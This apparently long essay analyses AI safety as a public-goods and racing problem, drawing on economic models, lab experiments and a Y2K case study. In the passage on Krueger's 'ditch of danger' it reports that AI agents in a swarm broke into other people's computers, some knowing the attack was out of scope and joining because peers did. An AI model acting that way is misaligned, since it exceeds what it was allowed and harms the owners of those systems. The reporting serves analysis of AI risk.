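"Success" in this model covers two different jobs. Someone has to find a method for making AI safe, and then everyone who builds dangerous AI has to use it.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished two kinds of shared good that roughly match these jobs: best-shot goods, where only the best contribution counts, and weakest-link goods, where only the worst does. Another economist, Hal Varian, illustrates the difference with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. The safety of a city with several walls depends on the highest one, while the safety of a city with a single wall of uneven height depends on the wall's lowest point.

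Finding an alignment method is mostly a best-shot problem. If one laboratory discovers how to align a powerful system and publishes the method, it doesn't matter that fifty others failed. Adopting the method can be a weakest-link problem, because a single careless developer might be able to cause a catastrophe for everyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) divides safety work in a similar way. Its best-shot category includes fundamental advances in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. Its weakest-link category includes basic safety measures and monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI.

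Hirshleifer predicted that people would free ride, or leave the work to others, less when safety depends on the weakest link. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed his prediction in laboratory experiments. Free riding was least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. Someone who neglects a weakest link suffers from it directly, but with a best-shot good they can hope that somebody else will provide it. This suggests that companies may do too little of the most basic alignment research if each expects to read about it in another company's papers.

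The problem with weakest-link goods is instead that the least motivated party sets the standard. Suppose *x* units of safety effort give a developer a 1 − *e*^(−*x*) chance of success, each unit costs *k*, and success is worth *v* to the developer. The developer does best by stopping when the chance of success reaches 1 − *k*/*v*. A developer that values success at 100*k* will therefore stop at 99%, while one that values it at only 5*k* will stop at 80%.

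When the two need to find a method that both can use, the first developer does the work and both get 99%. When each has to apply the method before either is safe, they get 80% at best, and the more careful developer has no reason to exceed that. Adding developers makes it more likely that one of them has very little to lose or finds safety very expensive. Varian shows that if costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as the number of parties grows. If the parties are identical, their number makes no difference, and each party's best choice for itself is also best for the group.

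The law can strengthen a weakest link, but making the parties pay for the damage when the system fails isn't enough. In Varian's model, courts generally also need a standard of due care, so they can penalise only those who fall short of it. For AI, someone would have to work out what due care requires, which is largely technical work.

Adoption may not always be a weakest-link problem, though. If careful developers' systems could contain the damage done by a careless developer, safety would depend on something closer to total effort, and a few holdouts would be tolerable. Nobody knows which will be true of advanced AI.

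### How large an efficiency gap society can handle

Success is all or nothing in the toy model, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano treats it as a matter of degree in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital. He can therefore ask how much technical progress is enough.

He calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as anything else people could build with available technology. He calls it safe if it works as its users would want, and in particular if they keep effective control of most of the money or influence it acquires. Efficiency can be measured as the cost of the cheapest system that does the same task divided by the system's own cost. A safe system with 10% efficiency therefore costs ten times as much as its cheapest rival, and one with 90% efficiency costs about 11% more. Safety can be measured as the share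 of the system's output that the user can expect to capture.

The efficiency gap is how much less efficient a safe AI system is than the most efficient unsafe system that does the same task. Christiano thinks that closing the gap completely would deal with the most serious concerns about AI, however badly society coordinates. If people coordinate so well that nobody invests in unsafe systems, the size of the gap doesn't matter. Between these extremes, better technical work makes up for worse coordination and vice versa, because a smaller gap gives people less to gain by cheating and gives others more time to respond to those who do.

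Christiano thinks there is a good chance that society could handle a 10% productivity gap between safe and unsafe AI systems, but that it probably couldn't handle a tenfold one, because advantages compound. He estimates that a tenfold advantage would multiply the relative influence of those who use unsafe systems by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade.

He doesn't show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the world economy grows by about 3.5% a year and capital earns about 7%. Ten times these rates are 35% and 70%. With continuous compounding, ten years at 35% multiplies an investment by *e*^3.5, or about 33, and ten years at 70% multiplies it by *e*^7, or about 1,100. (Since everyone else is growing too, the gain in relative influence is really closer to 23 and 545, which hardly changes the argument.)

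A 10% advantage raises the rates only from 3.5% to 3.85% and from 7% to 7.7%. Over a decade, users of unsafe systems would then gain about 4% to 7% on everyone else. If a thousandth of the world's capital started out in unsafe AI, then at the 7% rate of return a tenfold advantage would raise that share to about a third in ten years, while a 10% advantage would leave it at barely more than a thousandth.

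Ordinary measures might cover a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems. Researchers generally prefer to work on projects they think are good for people, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage, and regulation would only need to add a little to it. The most productive economies could manage this without the rest of the world. Countries would need a much stronger agreement to suppress unsafe systems that were many times cheaper than safe ones, and Christiano would be surprised if they achieved it. He compares it to nuclear disarmament.

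Some technical progress is therefore worth much more than the rest. Raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% probably brings them within the range society can handle. Raising it from 1% to 10% leaves them outside that range, though the improvement looks just as impressive in the laboratory. Going from 90% to 100% isn't very important either. But this ranking depends on what society can handle. If governments became able to enforce a ban on systems ten times cheaper than the safe ones, the step from 1% to 10% would become the valuable one. In Christiano's model, then, alignment is not separable in value, even though he defines it with little reference to politics.

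Christiano makes an exception for very fast progress, though he doesn't think it likely. If the first developer of advanced AI could overtake the world within weeks, using safe systems that were ten times less efficient might only mean taking ten weeks instead of one. That delay would be fine unless a rival was close behind.

Some of the most promising methods seem too expensive for companies to adopt on their own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares alignment techniques by how many ways each could fail. The two with the fewest in theory are Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain the world without acting in it, and iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers repeatedly train a system to imitate what people can do with the help of its earlier versions. Both would be expensive, and according to the paper, private companies would be unlikely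 to pay for them for fear of falling behind.

The largest weakness in Christiano's argument is that it concerns a gradual loss of influence. He warns against relying on conclusions that are very sensitive to the model, and his own may be one of them. A system that could kill a great many people at once wouldn't need decades of compound growth first. If such systems are possible, safety depends on every developer, and a gap of 10% might be enough to tempt one of them to take the risk.

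### When better alignment adds to the danger

In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other safety researchers, David Krueger (2023) argues that technical progress can do harm, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that its value varies but is never negative.

He calls the problem the ditch of danger. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do anything useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and its developer then has a huge incentive to deploy it. Suppose a system would have a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe if people used it widely, but it is so unreliable that nobody does. The risk is zero. Researchers reduce the chance to one in a hundred, which makes the system good enough to sell, and the risk rises to 1%. It only comes down again if they keep going. (These numbers are invented.)

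The developer sells the system because it keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk. Krueger's example is a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He says he would like to think he wouldn't deploy it, but that if many people had this choice, we would probably all die quickly.

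The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face fits his description, because the AI agents were good enough for someone to run a swarm of them but still broke into other people's computers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* recounts that the evaluation organisation METR found some of the agents recognised that the attack was not intended and took part anyway. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

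Still, enough progress on alignment would bring the risk back down. Companies already sell AI systems on a large scale, so stopping alignment research now wouldn't return anyone to the time when AI was too unreliable to use. It would leave them with AI that is reliable enough to use but not reliable enough to be safe. Krueger's argument is stronger for uses that people haven't yet handed over to AI, such as running a power grid without supervision, because a modest improvement might lead them to do so.

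Krueger also dislikes the phrase "alignment tax", a common name for the extra cost of an aligned system, because it suggests that anyone who pays will get an aligned system. Part of the tax is the work of finding out whether a system is safe. An organisation may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI system that works without people could make the same decision in milliseconds. This suggests that the efficiency gap may be wide even after researchers have found a good method, because checking the results takes people's time.

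Krueger also doesn't think perfect alignment would be enough. He asks what would happen if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. Laws and customs that work partly because people aren't clever enough to exploit them would probably fail. If Sam Altman alone did, one person would have far too much power. The first case resembles a world in which AI obeys whoever uses it, and the second a world in which it obeys only its developer. If Krueger is right, technical success without good institutions is not enough, and the formula in which either is enough is too optimistic.

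### Whether alignment is still worth pursuing

Andrew Critch, Krueger's co-author in 2020, argued in 2024 that any technical advance in AI can be dangerous, depending on who uses it. He gave three examples. People can use an obedient AI system to help build a dangerous one. Tools for understanding how a model works internally also help developers improve it, which may speed up a race. And a truthful AI system will give accurate answers to someone who asks how to build something dangerous. Critch added that advances in alignment nearly always bring advanced AI closer, because when there is a better way to make AI do what people want, companies quickly use it to ship products and build tools for their own developers.

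He wanted researchers to think explicitly about who would receive their ideas and how those people would use them, but he didn't conclude that people should give up alignment research. Critch and Krueger had already tried to think this way in 2020, when they described 29 research directions and discussed the possible side effects of each. They remarked that leaving out every direction with possible bad effects would have produced "a very empty document".

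It might help to favour the safety work that does least to make AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues put monitoring tools, testing procedures, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms in this group. They think technical alignment research and reliability improvements are much harder to separate from capability. The division isn't clean, because they list tools for explaining a model's behaviour as separable but also warn that understanding models better could lead to more sophisticated and riskier uses.

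In one of several published replies to Critch, a reader objected that if an AI system destroys the world because its user told it to, then alignment worked and something else went wrong. This is right under the narrow meaning of alignment, but it concerns definition, while Critch was concerned with value. The same reader argued more persuasively that someone who thinks AI is much more likely to destroy the world because nobody can control it than because it obeys the wrong people should expect research on obedience to help. This holds even though the research could be misused, and even if it speeds up development.

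Suppose, using invented numbers, that a line of research lowers the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control from 10% to 6%, and raises the chance of one through misuse from 1% to 2%. The total falls from about 11% to about 8%, so the research is worth doing. If it instead raised the chance of a catastrophe through misuse to 6%, the total would rise to about 12%, and the research would leave the world slightly worse off.

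Another reader thought some technical work was clearly good, such as demonstrations of how easily people can strip a model of its safeguards, or tests for dangerous capabilities. Someone else replied that this work was good because the researchers had published their results, and that a shady company could keep the same results to itself and use them to get round the safeguards. This exchange somewhat supports Critch, since the value of even the best examples depended on who received the work.

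Critch's literal claim seems correct, but not very strong. Nobody can guarantee that a better brake will save lives, since some drivers will respond by going faster, but people should still fit good brakes. The benefit depends on how much faster they drive. Similarly, the benefit of alignment work depends on how developers respond when alignment gets easier or better, which Critch and Christiano had disagreed about in an earlier exchange.

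Christiano thought that developers trade alignment off against other goals, so they end up with more of it when it gets easier. Critch thought that developers mostly release a system once it is reliable enough to give them a competitive advantage. Progress in alignment makes the released systems safer if Christiano is right, but if Critch is right, its main effect is to bring the release forward, and the systems are about as dangerous as they would have been anyway. They didn't settle the disagreement, partly because, as Critch pointed out, confidentiality agreements cover much of the relevant information about companies' plans and standards.

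## How technical knowledge changes what rivals choose to do

Critch and Christiano disagreed about how developers respond when AI gets easier to align. People also respond to what they learn about a danger, because new knowledge can change their incentives even when their goals stay the same.

Suppose two companies face a disaster that would cost each of them 5, and each can pay 2 towards preventing it. In the first case, engineers have worked out that the disaster is certain unless both companies pay, and impossible if both do. In the second case, nobody knows how much protection is enough, so the disaster is certain if neither pays, and each payment lowers its probability by 0.3.

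| Company A's average loss | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Both payments known to be needed and enough:** A pays | 2 | 7 |
| A doesn't pay | 5 | 5 |
| **Each payment lowers the chance by 0.3:** A pays | 4 | 5.5 |
| A doesn't pay | 3.5 | 5 |

The price and the disaster are the same in both versions, but the incentives differ. The first version is a stag hunt, in which A does best to pay if B pays and to keep its money if B doesn't. A should therefore pay if it is more than 40% sure that B will. The second version is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better not to pay whatever B does, because paying 2 reduces its expected loss by only 1.5 (0.3 × 5). Yet both companies would be better off if both paid, since each would lose 4 instead of 5.

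A payment that lowers the chance of disaster by *d* is worth 5*d* to the company that makes it and 10*d* to the two companies together. The payment benefits the pair if *d* is above 0.2, but a company will make it unprompted only if *d* is above 0.4. Researchers who find a more effective precaution can therefore turn a problem that needs penalties into one that needs only trust. Research can also have the opposite effect. If two companies are paying because they believe their payments are enough, an honest report that nobody knows whether they are enough may end the arrangement.

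### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to twenty poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member, but if the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding.

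Ten groups played each of four versions. In the first, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the second, they also knew this, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was €15 but the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and a computerised spinning wheel set that number after everyone had bought their chips. In the fourth, both the loss and the number of chips needed were uncertain.

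When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, including all ten that didn't know how large the loss would be. In each of the two groups that failed, one person bought far fewer chips than promised. When the students didn't know the threshold, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss. Sixteen bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it. The students in the third version pledged slightly more than those in the first (15.8 chips each on average, against 14.7), but they bought only about half what they pledged.

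A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down by keeping the average threshold at 150 chips and varying the range around it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. The chip is therefore worth 15/*R* euros to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays. At a price of €1, it is worth buying only if *R* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. The chip is worth buying for the group at much wider ranges, because it protects ten people.

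| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 and a range of 20, which is where the formula puts the break. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results so exactly that they are probably the same groups, so they shouldn't count twice.)

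The pattern suggests that more research on a danger may not make cooperation steadily easier. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four fifths of the uncertainty but didn't save a single group. Most of the difference came from narrowing it further, from 20 to 10.

### How far the experiments apply to AI

The students knew the odds exactly, but nobody knows them for AI. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier threshold experiments treated uncertainty as a known set of probabilities. Researchers disagree about whether not knowing the odds makes cooperation harder still. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that groups without them did worse in some studies, while other studies found no significant effect. AI may also have no sharp threshold. That would probably make cooperation harder, since even an uncertain threshold produces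 more cooperation than none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in the experiment, but this may not hold for AI, where some experts think the loss may be zero. In the experiment, the smallest possible loss was €10, and a student who bought nothing while the others did their share saved only €5.25, so everyone had good reason to pay their share whatever loss the wheel landed on.

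The biggest difference is that a student who let the group down saved only a few euros, whereas a developer who presses ahead may hope to dominate an industry. The research group AI Impacts compares developers to cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one. Whether they should hurry depends on whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) similarly argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only while both sides believe they can control the systems they are racing to build. Shared evidence that powerful systems escape their operators' control would move it towards a stag hunt.

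Evidence of danger may not be enough to slow a race if the prize is large. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even a disaster short of extinction would not slow a winner-take-all race.

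People may also pay less attention to the size of a risk than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game presented as a race to develop AI. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%. They chose it more often when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these last two comparisons in advance. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game didn't test how people treat a shared danger. Still, it suggests that a better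 estimate of the danger could matter less to a developer than learning that a rival is ahead.

### Knowing how close a rival is

The best-known model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about what teams learn about their rivals. It has *n* teams, each with a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by lowering its safety.

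Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, the team chooses full safety.

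Now suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best team leads the second by *Δ*. To overtake a leader that chooses safety *s*, the second team would have to drop its own safety to *s* − *Δ*. That would also be its expected payoff, because a team's safety level is its chance of building a working AI, and building one is worth 1. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly *Δ*/*e*, and the smaller its lead, the less safety it chooses.

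There is also a case in between, in which each team knows only its own skill and the weak teams gamble. For two teams, the equations give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but it isn't a practical policy because developers can't forget what they know about themselves. That leaves secrecy and openness, and the last row shows that openness can be safer. Under the model's equations, it is safer whenever *μ* is no larger than *e* and enmity is below its maximum of 1. Almost every team cuts corners in that situation, but a team that can see it is well ahead can cut fewer.

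A later model, from *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), is more favorable to openness. When states learn about each other, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but slash safety to win if they find they are close. Overall, openness is less risky than secrecy unless a small lead nearly settles who wins. According to the article, a state that overestimates its rival may also put too much into capability and too little into safety.

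Decisiveness also matters in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which examines whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The advantage from racing against a country that pauses is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *s* is the racer's level of safety and *σ* is the uncertainty about the technology. Suppose two countries are equally capable, and one races with a safety level of 0.85 while the other pauses. The racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 54% if *σ* is 1, and to 82% if *σ* is 0.1. So countries may find racing more tempting when they learn more precisely which investments produce a winning system.

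### When safer technology makes rivals bolder

Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risks as safety improves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows when this can cancel the benefit of safety research. In the paper's model, two states compete to deploy a new technology. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker one. More powerful versions are more likely to win the competition.

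Below level 3, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build causes a disaster with probability *δ*₀. A version one step weaker has a lower risk, *δ*₁. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Very roughly, a state will deploy the stronger version if the extra risk of disaster is smaller than *e* times the reduction in its chance of losing.

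In one of their examples, enmity is low (*e* = 0.3), *δ*₁ is 5%, and the two states start at levels 2 and 1. If *δ*₀ is below about 17%, both states deploy the strongest version they have at every stage. Between 17% and 20%, the weaker state can hold back. Above 20%, the stronger state can wait too. If the weaker state then catches up, both deploy only the safer version.

Suppose engineers lower *δ*₀ from 21% to 16%. At 21%, both states wait. With the example's other settings, the laggard has a three in seven chance of drawing level before the leader reaches level 3, and the chance of disaster from then on is about 9%, so the overall risk is about 4%. At 16%, the leader deploys immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 17%, roughly four times as high, even though the technology is safer. Even if engineers got *δ*₀ down almost to 5%, the overall risk would be a little over 5%, still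 higher than the original 4%.

This resembles Krueger's ditch of danger, except that competition with a rival makes each side enter it faster. The effect reverses when both states already deploy their strongest version at every stage. They can't become any less cautious, so every further gain in safety lowers the risk. Hostile rivals reach that point sooner because they accept more danger to avoid losing. Safety research is therefore more likely to help between very hostile rivals than between mildly hostile ones, although the mildly hostile ones are safer to begin with. In this model, reducing hostility never raises the risk.

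Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead. The first suggestion seems hard to follow. A researcher would have to know which rivals are holding back from deploying and how close they are to changing their minds. A researcher who guessed wrong would withhold a useful method from people who were going to deploy anyway.

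The same model shows why a state that is slightly behind can be the most dangerous one. If it is hostile and its older technology has a decent chance of winning, it gambles on that technology, and the risk falls when it catches up. It waits if it is less hostile or its technology is poor, and the risk then rises when it catches up. A leader may be able to persuade it to wait. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

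### Rivals who can watch and respond

A newer model gives more reason for hope about safety research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change how fast they develop their capabilities at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is ahead of safety. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's.

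Suppose for simplicity that disasters strike at the same rate, *λ*, however far ahead of safety the leader is. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a lasting agreement to keep pace with safety. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace is stable and all-out racing isn't. In between, both are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt.

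With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A disaster rate of 0.3 is too low to restrain the firms, so they race. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same disaster rate is high enough to make racing unstable. Faster safety research helps because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. If safety is already far behind, though, the leading firm may race anyway, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

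This is nearly the opposite of what Stafford and colleagues found, but they considered a different kind of progress. In their example, engineers make a dangerous system somewhat less dangerous, which tempts someone to use it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that engineers keep raising the level of capability that is entirely safe, so rivals lose little by waiting. Real alignment research probably does some of each, and nobody can yet certify a level of capability as entirely safe.

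The firms in this model also benefit from seeing each other's work. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, the firms keep restraining themselves only if that delay is short enough. Because they can respond to cheating, they can use information about each other to deter it. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and can't react afterward, so they can use such information only to decide how hard to race.

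Sharing the technology itself could go further, by removing the reason to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories as AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. In the model, this period takes 18 months if the laboratories race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, it takes 69 months, with a chance of about 4%. If every laboratory published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the 69-month pace without a limit. Real laboratories publish late and keep some results back, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

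These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the competition to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed. The comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages. Forcing each laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, an agreement like this can lower the risk by increasing safety work, but it doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains just as much by going faster.

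## Y2K: finding the fault, repairing it and getting everyone to act

The firms and states in those models are invented, but the year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem confronted a huge number of real organisations with the same technical fault and deadline. Programmers had used two-digit years to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 many programs would treat 00 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the spending was the reason.

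### How two missing digits cause errors

Programs that stored years as two digits calculated a child's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a child born in 1995, this correctly gave 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999, but 00 − 95 = −95 in 2000. Some programs stopped at such a result, and others continued with it. Payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin calculated the age of a child born in 1995 as 95 and denied the parents a family subsidy. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) collects dozens of similar cases. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, led Y2K consulting at Deloitte & Touche, so he knew the work well but also had a stake in its reputation.

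Y2K errors began years before 2000. In 1992, 104-year-old Mary Bandar of Winona, US, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because two-digit years put her age at 92 − 88 = 4. Programs that calculated future dates could also fail early. A bank that offered 180-day deposits would have to handle dates in 2000 by the middle of 1999.

Programmers made related mistakes too. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2000 was a leap year. Some programmers knew about the exception for multiples of 100 but not that multiples of 400 are still leap years, so their code treated 2000 as an ordinary year. Those who knew only the rule about 4 got it right by luck. Other programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file, which worked until files included real records from 1999.

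*The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) says that computer science students at Cambridge had been hearing about the problem since the mid-1970s. In 1986 Ross Anderson worked for a bank that was about to spend four years installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His boss warned that the software would start failing in 1999, and that the bank would be able to use it for at most four years before having to replace it. The board had already approved the plan, and the response was vitriolic. The boss resigned, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on repairs.

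The bank had been told exactly what the fault was, and it didn't need any other company's cooperation to choose different software. It failed to act because its leaders had committed to a plan and the costs were years away. Some of the delay over Y2K was therefore due to ordinary bad management, not to missing knowledge or a coordination problem.

### Three ways to repair a program

The most thorough repair was date expansion, which meant storing all four digits of the year. It left no doubt about the century, but it required changing every program, file and database that held a date.

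Windowing was cheaper. It leaves two digits in the data and has the program work out the century from a cut-off. With a cut-off of 20, the program reads the years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and the years 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. If a bank chooses this cut-off and an insurer that exchanges data with it chooses 50, the bank reads the year 30 as 1930 and the insurer reads it as 2030.

| Year in the shared data | How the bank reads it | How the insurer reads it |
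|---|---|---|
| 05 | 2005 | 2005 |
| 35 | 1935 | 2035 |
| 72 | 1972 | 1972 |

The two firms now read every two-digit year from 20 to 49 exactly a century apart. If the insurer sends details of a policy that ends in 2035, the bank records it as having ended in 1935. If the bank sends details of a customer born in 1935, the insurer's program reads the birth year as 2035. Each program works correctly on its own. Before the repairs, both firms read 35 as 1935, so they could exchange the customer's date of birth without error until the insurer repaired its own software.

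This is mostly the same problem as two computer makers choosing a plug, since many cut-offs would work as long as both firms use the same one. But some firms had good reason to prefer different cut-offs. For example, no single cut-off suits both a pension fund with members born in 1925, which needs 25 to mean 1925, and a lender making 25-year loans in 2000, which needs it to mean 2025.

Date expansion solves that problem but requires a different agreement. A program that expects six characters for a date can't read a file that uses eight, so connected firms have to change over together or write a program that translates between the two formats. Thomas points out that this could involve a whole supply chain.

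Windowing was also a temporary fix, because a cut-off of 20 stopped working at the end of 2019. Thomas said that nobody knows how many systems will fail as they reach the end of their windows.

Many companies replaced their old systems instead of repairing them. Suppliers and consultants liked this option because it earned them more. Customers then asked for new features, the projects ran late, and some companies cut testing short to meet the deadline. After one hasty replacement, an Australian utility could no longer collect direct debits or send accurate bills. It ran out of money and the state government had to rescue it.

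In January 1997 the British Standards Institution published a standard, PD2000-1, that defined what a successful repair had to achieve. It has four rules:

1. No value for the current date may interrupt a system's operation.
2. Functions that use dates must behave consistently before, during and after 2000.
3. Wherever systems store or exchange dates, the century must be clear, either because the date includes it or because an unambiguous rule supplies it.
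4. Systems must treat 2000 as a leap year.

The rules are short and don't mention law, business or politics, so a Y2K repair could be defined separately from the work of coordinating it. They also gave people precise terms to put in contracts. But the third rule allows windowing without specifying a cut-off year, so connected firms still had to agree on one.

### Searching for the dates

People had to find the dates in their systems before they could repair them. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Many companies had also lost track of their own software. Thomas spoke to 60 IT directors from one large British group, and not one felt sure of being able to recreate their most important software without adding new mistakes. They typically explained that programmers had changed their own copies, left no record of the changes and then moved to other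 jobs.

The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its machinery. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those, or about three, had a fault. Kraft considered all the faulty ones critical, because it would have to destroy any food that it couldn't be sure was properly cooked.

Engineers had one great advantage, which was that they could set a clock forward and see what happened. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its assembly plant in Sterling Heights, Michigan, and turned the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system then refused to let anyone in or out. The machines that recorded working hours failed too, so the company couldn't have paid its staff. A year later, a Swedish nuclear utility that expected no trouble tried the same thing, and the reactor's computers didn't recognise the date and shut the reactor down. (Thomas takes the Swedish story from a secondary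 website, so it is less certain than the Chrysler one, which the company's chairman described himself.)

These tests were informative because engineers knew which input would cause the trouble and could supply it at any time, which is rarely true of AI. But a test at one plant couldn't show what would happen when the plant exchanged data with its suppliers. The General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, therefore wanted a lead agency to make sure organisations tested the most important processes from end to end, in effect asking for coordination to complete the diagnosis.

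The most frightening part of the search was checking embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and power stations. A British government campaign reported in 1998 that the world had about seven billion embedded systems and around 5% failed tests for Y2K. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives American predictions from late 1998 and early 1999 that 2–3% would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%, or one chip in 100,000.

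Part of the difference may come from what people counted as a failure. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a small body set up under the United Nations, reported that when equipment with embedded processors "failed", it often gave incorrect management information but kept working. Anderson describes a heart monitor at Cambridge that would print the wrong date on its tape. It would fail a Y2K test, but no patient would be worse off, because doctors normally interpreted the tape straight away and filed their own report.

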